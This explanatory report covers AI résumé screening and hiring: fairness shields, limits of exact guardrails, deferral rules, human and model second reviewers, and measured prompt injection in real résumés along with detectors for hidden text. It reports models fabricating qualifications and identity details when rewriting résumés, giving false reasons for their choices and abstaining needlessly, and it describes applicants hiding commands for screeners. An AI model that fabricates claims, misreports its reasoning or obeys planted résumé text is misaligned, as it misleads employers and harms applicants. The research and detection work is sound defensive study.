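The dynamic shield needed the fewest overrides because it allowed a larger gap. The energy shield achieved the smallest gap, but its random draw could give different decisions to two applicants with the same file, group and tally, which an employer would have trouble explaining to the rejected applicant.

### Fixing the count without improving the judgment

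Every shield of this kind uses group membership to decide when to override. In the example of 20 applicants, the shield accepts the last person because they belong to group B. Accepting a group A applicant with the same file and recommendation would have widened the gap. The override therefore breaks noninterference by design, and it may itself be disparate treatment under US law. A shield can also harm individuals directly if it closes a gap by rejecting someone from the favoured group whom the model recommended accepting.

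The shield also doesn't make the model's assessments more valid. Suppose the model wrongly penalises career breaks, which are more common in group B. The shield can't identify which group B applicants were rejected for that reason, so it may accept a weak candidate at the end of the batch while a strong one, rejected earlier because of a career break, stays rejected. Costs based on the model's confidence might not help, since a biased model can be confident about its wrong rejections.

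The need for overrides also does not go away. In the simplest setting for energy shields, the long-run share of overridden decisions equals the difference between the model's own acceptance rate and the rate the shield maintains. If a model accepts 65% of cases and the target is 50%, the shield has to reverse 15% of all decisions for as long as the system runs. The number of overrides is at least a useful warning that someone should examine the model.

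Cano and colleagues suggest that a shield could adjust a recommendation before the person making the final decision reads it. A recruiter might then look in the résumé for reasons behind an "accept" that came from the tally. The shield could instead defer the case, leaving the decision open and showing the recruiter a notice that the limit is close.

### The theorem on perfect guardrails

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) concerns a broader kind of filter, which reads a language model's output and blocks whatever a policy forbids. Such a filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact computable filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given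 text violates the policy.

An algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as an exact filter, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose an exact filter exists. To decide whether a text w is forbidden, one can try prompts and random seeds in a fixed order until the model produces w, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. Running the filter on w with that prompt then gives the answer, so this procedure decides the policy.

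If no algorithm can correctly decide for every text whether it is forbidden, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. An algorithm can check for a list of banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action when run. A monitor can still enforce a ban on the harmful action exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one in time.

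Practical guardrails can still make few mistakes under this theorem, because the infinitely many texts they misjudge may be so unlikely that they almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed probability distribution over outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden output and has an arbitrarily small chance of wrongly blocking a permitted one, though there may be no general method for constructing it. If outputs have a maximum length, a filter that makes no mistakes always exists in principle. A low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare texts a filter misjudges, but it is still informative about bias in ordinary use.

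A résumé screener that can answer only yes or no is well within the decidable cases, and so is a limit on the gap between two counts. But a filter that reads only the screener's answer can't detect whether the applicant's name affected a "no", because the output is the same either way.

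## Automated interviews and hiring pipelines: requiring evidence or deferring

An automated system can defer, or abstain, and pass an applicant's case on for more evidence or human review. It usually does this when its confidence is low, which doesn't help if training has left the model with high confidence in wrong answers. An experiment on automated interviews tested a stricter trigger based on evidence in the candidate's own words. Most of the recommendations that the system's final check withheld were correct according to the study's own reference labels.

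### When deferring is worth the cost

The standard rule for deferral comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and a deferral costs a smaller amount, c. If the model's preferred answer has probability p of being right, deciding has an expected cost of 1 − p, while deferring always costs c. The system should therefore decide only when

1 − p < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c.

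*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a deferral penalty of c = 0.2, where the system decides only if it is more than 80% sure. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system should always decide if c is above 0.5.

Inviting an unqualified candidate and rejecting a qualified one rarely cost an employer the same. Suppose the first mistake costs $200, the second costs $1,000, and a manual review costs $50. If q is the probability that the candidate is qualified, the expected cost is 200(1 − q) for an invitation and 1,000q for a rejection. The system should therefore invite candidates when q is above 0.75, reject them when it is below 0.05, and defer to a human reviewer in between. Counting the applicant's loss from a wrongful rejection, as well as the employer's, would lower the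 0.05 threshold. The cost of deferral can also vary from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A résumé, for example, takes less time to review than a recorded interview.

Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides without deferring. A system can usually lower its error rate by deciding fewer cases, so an error rate means little without the coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore recommends comparing methods at the same coverage.

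### Confident errors

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. It performs poorly when they are badly estimated, according to research cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). Suppose that 40% of candidates with a career break are qualified for a job, but a model estimates 3% by default. With the costs above, the system should send these candidates to a reviewer, but it rejects them all because 3% is below the 5% threshold.

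Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this kind of failure in image and text classifiers. They divided each of five datasets into groups, and average accuracy improved on all five as they raised the confidence threshold. But on photographs in which hair colour correlated with gender, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong. On a language task, having the model answer only half the cases overall raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

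Abstention worked better after the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, and it then improved accuracy for all of them. An operator should therefore correct a biased default before adding a confidence threshold, since the threshold may not catch the bias.

Language models also differ in how reliable their confidence is. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compared six models on sentences with gendered pronouns and found that Gemma 2's confidence was the least reliable. A confidence threshold that suits one model may therefore not suit its replacement.

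### Requiring evidence from an interview

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tests a system that defers when an interview answer contains too little evidence. For each competency, a model checks the answer against three criteria and labels the evidence on each one positive, negative or insufficient. It labels evidence negative only if the answer explicitly describes seriously deficient practice. If a software engineer never mentions testing, the model labels the evidence on testing insufficient, because the omission doesn't show that the engineer can't test software.

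The system then applies three checks:

1. Software searches the answer for the passages that the model quoted as evidence. This is a plain text match.
2. If any criterion has verified negative evidence, the recommendation is not to advance the candidate. If all three have verified positive evidence, the recommendation is to advance. In every other case the system defers.
3. The system compares its recommendations on three wordings of the same answer: a standard one, a conversational one and a concise one. If the wordings are equivalent in content, all three must get the same recommendation to advance or not to advance. Otherwise the system defers all three.

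The third check might be useful because, in an early trial, the evaluator advanced one version of an answer about duplicate orders and rejected two others meant to say the same thing.

The final test used 216 answers written by GPT-5.4-mini for 24 scenarios in software engineering, customer support and operations. Each scenario had one answer designed to be sufficient, one deficient and one incomplete, each worded three ways. For comparison, Alsayed tested plain scoring, in which a model gave each criterion 1 to 4 points. An average of at least 3 meant advancing the candidate, 1.5 or less meant not advancing them, and anything in between meant deferring the decision. The table shows how often each method's decisions differed from the reference labels.

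| Method | Answers decided | Coverage | Disagreements | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 154 | 71.3% | 3 | 1.9% |
| Evidence labels | 200 | 92.6% | 9 | 4.5% |
| Evidence labels and quotation check | 195 | 90.3% | 8 | 4.1% |
| All three checks | 184 | 85.2% | 7 | 3.8% |

The check across wordings reduced the number of decisions from 195 to 184. Of the 11 recommendations it withheld, only one had disagreed with the reference. By Chow's reasoning, the check is worthwhile only if one error does more harm than 11 deferrals. It did much better on an earlier validation set of the same size, where 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld had disagreed with the reference. There it would be worthwhile if one error did more harm than about 2.4 deferrals.

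All ten recommendations that had agreed with the reference came from sets in which two wordings received "advance" and the third received "defer". Because the rule required unanimity, a single "defer" blocked the other two results. Alsayed didn't test a majority rule, which would have kept all ten.

Plain scoring had the fewest disagreements partly because it deferred every middling score. It had four fewer disagreements than the full system, but it also decided 30 fewer answers than the full system's 184. Alsayed tested only one setting of each method, so the paper doesn't show how plain scoring would compare if its thresholds were widened until it also decided 184. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance, particularly because the 216 answers share 24 scenarios.

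A bigger problem is that the same model family wrote the answers and made most of the reference labels, and no occupational expert checked them independently. When the evaluator disagrees with a label, two automated judgments differ, and either could be wrong. If the evaluator and the labelling model both undervalued a certain way of speaking, they would agree, and the study would count that as a success. The study didn't compare demographic groups, so it can't show whether the checks reduce bias.

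Passing the quotation check shows only that the quoted words occur in the answer. Just six of 648 judgments on single criteria failed it. In Karvonen and Marks's résumé test, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same military career as a strength under one name and a weakness under another. Accurate quotations about that career would have passed the check both times.

### Qualifications that the pipeline invents

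Checking a quotation against its source is also of little use if an AI has already rewritten the source. Some hiring tools rewrite a résumé to fit a job advertisement, generate interview questions from the new version, and then give feedback on the candidate's answers. If the tool invents a qualification while rewriting the résumé, it can then generate a question that assumes the candidate has it.

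In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) ran a multi-stage hiring pipeline 180 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ten synthetic résumés and two job advertisements for each. The reported results cover only the first stage, résumé rewriting. The basic prompt didn't encourage the model to invent anything, yet 58 of 60 rewritten résumés contained at least one fabrication, and the average was 6.8 per résumé. More than half of the fabrications were new claims, while others inflated existing claims or dropped a qualifier such as "basic". The original résumés omitted names for privacy, and in six cases the model made up identity details.

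Takano tested two controls separately. The first was a prompt guardrail that prohibited unsupported additions, upgraded qualifiers and reinterpreted experience. The second was a human checkpoint, where a reviewer corrected each résumé against a list of the candidate's true claims. Each job advertisement contained a planted requirement that the candidate did not meet.

| Result for 60 rewritten résumés | No control | Prompt guardrail | Human checkpoint |
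|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fabrication | 97% | 50% | 75% |
| Average number of fabrications | 6.88 | 0.92 | 2.82 |
| Invented identity details | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Implied that the candidate met the planted requirement | 47% | 5% | 2% |

The first column shows the checkpoint's résumés before review, which closely matched the separate baseline runs. The guardrail removed far more fabrications, but half of the résumés still had at least one. The reviewer caught every invented identity and nearly every claim to meet the planted requirement, but only about 55% of the dropped qualifiers and new claims. The review also introduced an error into one résumé that had none.

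Takano recommends using both controls, which seems sensible because they missed different things, but no run tested them together. Takano was also the only reviewer and had a complete list of true claims. Recruiters usually have no such list, though software that highlighted changes from the original résumé could make checking easier. A language model from another company counted the fabrications. In a check of 20 résumés, it correctly judged whether a résumé contained any fabrication in 18 cases.

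The newer Claude Fable 5 invented no identities in a smaller test with the basic prompt, but 18 of its 20 résumés contained other fabrications, with an average of 4.65 each.

Résumés for candidates with two specialities contained more fabrications than others, 7.9 per résumé compared with 6.1. The model tended to merge the two fields, for example by turning experience in German legal practice into leadership of a translation and localisation programme. The evidence is weak because there was only one résumé for each degree of distance between fields, but it suggests that career changers could be especially exposed. They may win an interview on a false claim and then have to answer questions about it.

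The pipeline makes these changes even when no one tampers with it. Keeping the applicant's original file and checking every later claim against it would expose many of the changes. An evidence check that searched only the rewritten résumé would accept an invented certificate as genuine.

### Choosing the better candidate

A screener that works from accurate documents and supports each judgment with a quotation may still choose the weaker applicant. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with pairs of résumés whose correct order was known. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three of those qualifications, and stronger versions by adding the same number of the employer's preferred qualifications.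 One candidate in each pair therefore had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different wording and different signals of race and gender. A valid screener should choose the better candidate in an unequal pair and abstain on an equal one. The table shows six of the nine models. The ranges in the middle columns cover résumés written by two models.

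| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Abstained on equal candidates for software jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

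The largest models did well when candidates differed by three qualifications, but missed roughly 10% or more of the closest pairs. Close pairs are probably common in real hiring, where many applicants meet most of the requirements. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Llama 3.3 70B performed worst on close pairs even though it rarely picked the weaker candidate. About 94% of its errors across all unequal pairs were needless abstentions. It was right on 44% of the pairs in its hardest set. If abstentions made up the same share of its errors there, it decided only about 47% of those pairs and was right on about 93% of the ones it decided. Most other models also erred mainly by abstaining, but 65% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were choices of the weaker candidate. Castleman and colleagues consider needless abstention the safer error because a reviewer can still pick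 the stronger candidate, but an employer would have to pay for those reviews.

Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, usually recognised a better candidate but still picked one in 63% of the software pairs where the two were equally qualified. The models' explanations for such choices were sometimes false, such as that one résumé had better formatting when the two looked alike. When awards or memberships signalled race and gender, models picked white men over equally qualified candidates 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other three groups. When only names did, the rate was 10% to 12% for all four groups, as Castleman and colleagues report in the extended version of the paper.

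The models may do worse in practice than in these tests. When the researchers built pairs from real résumés posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. Real candidates also tend to have different strengths, so often neither is better on every count. The study tests whether a model recognises listed qualifications, which is only part of predicting who would do the job well.

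### Equal scores from a screener that can't judge

A screener can pass a fairness test because it does not assess candidates. One that picks candidates at random will have an impact ratio close to 1 over many applicants, and so will one that gives everybody the same score. Nguyen and Tan's bias score had the same weakness, since a model that rejected everyone got a perfect result.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a less extreme case among free consumer chatbots. For a job as a human resources manager, Grok 3 gave 92 points out of 100 to both a human resources professional and a bank call centre manager, and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, gave the same three résumés 83, 61 and 24, respectively.

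In a separate name-swap test, Grok gave the finance and human resources résumés each the same average score under every group of names. An auditor who ran only that test would have rated it among the fairest systems in the study. Webster used just three main résumés, so the results are limited evidence about these products in general, but they show why a name-swap test is not enough on its own. Before relying on a small gap between groups, an employer should check that the screener scores clearly qualified candidates higher than clearly unqualified ones.

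Conversely, a model may nearly always identify the better candidate and still favour one group whenever two candidates are equally qualified, so Castleman and colleagues measure validity and fairness separately.

### Which groups a system defers

Deferral can itself create a disparity if a system defers one group more often than another. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that two groups have equal coverage, meaning the share of cases the system decides rather than defers, at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. In the paper's tests on models that match images with text, the score that gave the most even coverage on one dataset could do less well on another, so an operator has to measure coverage by group on its own applicants.

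Deferral rates can be similar across some groups and differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer mathematics questions. With a target of deferring 20% of cases, the models deferred 19–22% for each gender. But they deferred 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones, probably because older students had harder questions. In hiring or lending, a similar difference could come from sparse records instead.

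The effect of deferring depends on what happens to the deferred applications. Suppose a screener decides 90% of applications from group A and 70% from group B, and shortlists half of those it decides in each group. An audit that covers only the decided cases finds an impact ratio of 1. If the employer fills its interview slots before anyone reads the deferred files, the overall selection rates are 45% and 35%, and the ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. If reviewers read every deferred file and shortlist half of them too, the ratio returns to 1, though applicants from group B still wait longer on average.

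*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that sending uncertain credit decisions to manual review can be unlawful indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A model's predictions may be more uncertain for a group that is poorly represented in past lending data, so a single uncertainty threshold would send more of its members to manual review, which is slower and less consistent. To justify the threshold, the lender would have to show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and would have to consider alternatives such as recalibrating the model or showing the loan officer the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues think the warning is easier to defend in law, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. They make a legal argument and do not provide new measurements of how often lenders defer each group.

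Another option is to change what triggers a deferral. The method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) abstains on a subgroup only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both a consistent yes and a consistent no, so it doesn't defer a subgroup just for being small. However, a method that depends on recorded outcomes can still reproduce errors in those outcomes.

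## A second reviewer, human or model

When a system defers a case, somebody has to decide it, and many employers and lenders also have a person check the decisions a model makes on its own. Security engineers use a similar safeguard called the two-person rule, under which nobody can carry out a critical action alone. For example, two officers must turn separate keys to launch a missile, and a bank clerk who enters a payment needs a colleague to approve it. The rule works best if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Independence is a risky assumption when the second reviewer has already seen the model's recommendation, or is another model trained on much the same text.

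### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad decisions, and a bad decision goes through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. More generally, if each has a miss rate of p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same cases. At a correlation of 0.6, both reviewers miss 6.4% of cases (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064).

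| Correlation between misses | Bad decisions that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Security guidance addresses collusion, one way two reviewers can fail together. The US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, suggests rotating the people who give the two approvals. Rotation makes it harder for a pair to conspire, but it doesn't help if every reviewer sees the same score first.

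*Two-person control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, also requires that each person be able to detect incorrect procedures. A recruiter who checks rejections one at a time often can't detect a biased pattern.

### People who screen with a biased recommendation

People sometimes follow automated advice without questioning it, a tendency called automation bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how much biased recommendations change people's hiring choices in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Their experiment, led from the University of Washington, produced usable data from 528 US participants, who completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, with average pay of $110,000–135,000, and eight were low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, paying $30,000–35,000.

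In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other people had rated all four work histories as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so their choices showed which group they favoured.

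Participants did the first task without a recommendation. They then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated all the recommendations and based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such résumés. The table shows how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

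| Recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favours white candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favours non-white candidates about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favours non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without a recommendation or with a neutral one. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched them, with no statistically significant difference. They resisted only severe bias, and only slightly. The evidence is weaker for moderate bias than for severe bias because three of the eight comparisons between moderate bias and an unbiased baseline were not significant.

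Participants gave up little by following the advice, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. The experiment therefore shows that people fail to correct a model's bias among similar candidates, where a default has the most influence, but not that they would follow a model's advice to choose a clearly worse candidate. The participants were online workers, most with little or no hiring experience, but those with more experience did not choose significantly differently.

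Scepticism about the tool protected participants from some biases more than others. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Reviewers may therefore overlook bias in favour of minority candidates, which is common in newer models.

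Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. Taking it first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% fall in their selection for low-status jobs. The overall interaction between test timing and job status was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The paper also does not report a significant interaction between test timing and the model's recommendations, so these results are weak evidence that the test makes people more resistant to a biased model.

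### Professionals who knew the system was biased

Experienced professionals followed advice much less closely in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

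One group decided alone, another had help from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had help from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic systems equally often. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard automated advice. Most participants would have earned more by following the advice. But the generic system still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair system showed no gender bias, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system also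 shifted choices against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

A reviewer can therefore reject much of a model's advice and still pass on its bias. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Should people be able to overrule the score?

The case for human override is that a person may have information the model lacks. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) argues that real circumstances are often too complex for purely automated credit models and ambiguous cases need human judgment. A loan officer might learn, for example, that an applicant's missed payments came from a hospital stay that has since ended. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study also thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than a system could.

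The best-known field evidence on the other side is from Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015). *Discretion in Hiring* studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. Half of all workers in these jobs left within about 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The test was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer.

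If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did so more often should have made better hires. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. They divided the number of exceptions in each applicant pool by the maximum possible to get an exception rate. The data after testing began covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, and the exception rate averaged 22%.

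Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation higher exception rate was associated with 6–7% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location. Managers also passed over some applicants but hired them in a later month. Of these, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Hourly output data, which covered only some of the firms, showed no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

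The study wasn't a randomised experiment. Its data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made exceptions. The result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires. The finding may not apply to more complex jobs. Hoffman and colleagues cite other research in which human reviewers of scientific proposals contributed information that CVs and metrics lacked.

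The result also depends on the quality of the test, whose developers had matched applicants' answers to later job performance. The result is a good reason to limit overrides of a score that predicts job performance, but not of a language model whose predictions nobody has compared with how people actually perform. Roy and colleagues cite the result as a reason for organisations to decide deliberately who may grant exceptions.

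### Using a second model

A second model is cheaper than a second person, and it can review a case without being shown the first model's answer. But it may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, tested with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, tested with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would seem plausible to any reader.

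The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated some of the pairings themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because a mistake in the human rating would count as an error by both models.

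Models from different companies learn from overlapping text and go through similar later training. If that text associates career breaks with weak candidates, both models can learn to rate those candidates lower, and the second will confirm the first one's unfair rejection. Switching vendors may not help much, because in the résumé test, models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different ones. More accurate models had more similar errors in all three datasets, so an employer that picks the two best models may get two that misjudge the same applicants.

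Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the top 25% of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, as can happen when one vendor serves many employers, they would interview the same 25% and reject the other 75%. Not every rejection would be an error, since some applicants would be poor fits for the job.

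In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose among their offers. Firms were worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used the same model. But the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because those the model rated highly had several offers to choose from. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

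Larger panels of models add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The study converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

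where k is the number of models. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. However many models of this kind one added, the total could never exceed about 2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from different companies, had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.603. That is almost the same as the 0.6 in the example of two reviewers.

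The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rough estimate, panels of people were equivalent to twice as many independent votes as the panel of models. People often disagreed on these language tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to hiring.

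A second model of a different type may still make the same errors as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which other vendors sell for such judgments, and found that their errors were correlated. Shared tendencies from training are one possible cause, but unclear scoring rules and disagreement among the human raters could also contribute.

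### Review designs with and without evidence

The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues supports correcting the model before anyone reviews its output, at least for gender bias. Reviewers who were warned that a system was biased still followed it as much as they followed the fair one. Reviewers also do better when they have information the model lacks or ignores. For example, a person with a list of a candidate's true claims corrected fabrications in rewritten résumés.

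Having reviewers judge an application before they see the score is sensible, but these experiments support it only indirectly. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly when they had no recommendation, but the study didn't test whether people keep to a first judgment after a biased model contradicts it. An employer could record the reviewer's first judgment and not allow changes, but somebody would then have to read every file in full. The reviewer's own preferences would also remain. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality.

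Several other designs are still only proposals. In follow-up interviews and workshops run by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants and experts suggested clearer guidance on when to override, checks on overrides, and feedback on how decisions turned out. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, particularly for managers who make many, or tying managers' pay more closely to how their hires perform. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and would hurt those who do know better. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would be more independent.

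An employer could measure how much its second reviewer adds by planting 200 clearly wrong decisions, such as rejections of fully qualified invented applicants, in the normal flow of work. If each reviewer misses 10% of them, the number missed by both would be about two if their misses are independent and about 13 if their misses have a correlation of 0.6. The second reviewer should see whatever they normally see, including the model's recommendation, because that information may lead both reviewers to miss the same errors.

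## Applicants and insiders who try to steer a résumé screener

A second reviewer guards mainly against unintentional mistakes. Several standard security controls work well against attackers, including applicants who plant text for the model to read and employees who ask it for decisions they have no authority to make. These controls separate the employer's instructions from everything else the model reads and check who is making a request, but they do not correct how the model judges an honest résumé.

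### How many applicants hide text

Applicants who try prompt injection add text to a résumé to influence the model, usually hidden so that software extracts it but a recruiter doesn't see it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for such text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

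The researchers flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total (1.19% of the newer set and 0.91% of the older one). Over 90% of the flagged résumés in each set contained hidden qualifications rather than commands. These were most often lists of skills, and sometimes invented experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement. About 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of the total, contained a hidden command.

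Applicants were already hiding keywords in their résumés in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, presumably to influence software that searched for matching words. Much of the hidden text may therefore not have been aimed at language models.

In the older set, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share also fell in the newer set, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article (Kingery, 2026), reports that the number of such résumés still rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Since the share was falling, the increase must have come from growth in the total number of résumés. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the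 2024 rise in the share and that fear of detection caused the later decline, but they tested neither explanation.

Other estimates vary widely. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that Greenhouse, a hiring platform, found such tricks in about 1% of résumés in the first half of 2025. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI, though it told The Independent that the share across all its résumés was probably in single digits.

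In a Greenhouse survey covered by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers said they had used hidden prompts. A detector could still find hidden prompts in only 1% of résumés, because one person may submit many résumés and hide prompts in only a few. If each of those job seekers hid a prompt in one out of 40 applications, about 1% of all résumés would contain one.

### Detecting text that a reader can't see

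Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, both using GPT-5. The layout detector first uses rules to flag text a person would struggle to see, based on its size, its contrast with the background and how much of it shows on the rendered page. The rules flag roughly 2% of résumés. GPT-5 then processes only the flagged passages and classifies each as attempted manipulation or something harmless, such as part of a watermark.

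The page-comparison detector gives an image-reading model a picture of every page and the text that software extracted from the file. The model looks for anything in the extracted text that is missing from the picture.

The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand to measure precision, the share of flagged résumés that contain deliberately hidden text.

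| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberately hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Layout detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

If 60% of the 276 layout-only cases are genuine, the layout detector was right about 683 of its 793 flags, a precision of 86.1%. The page comparison had a higher precision, 92.7%, although it sometimes reported visible text as hidden. It took about 25 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.4 seconds and 0.01 cents for the layout detector, so the researchers used the layout detector for the full measurement.

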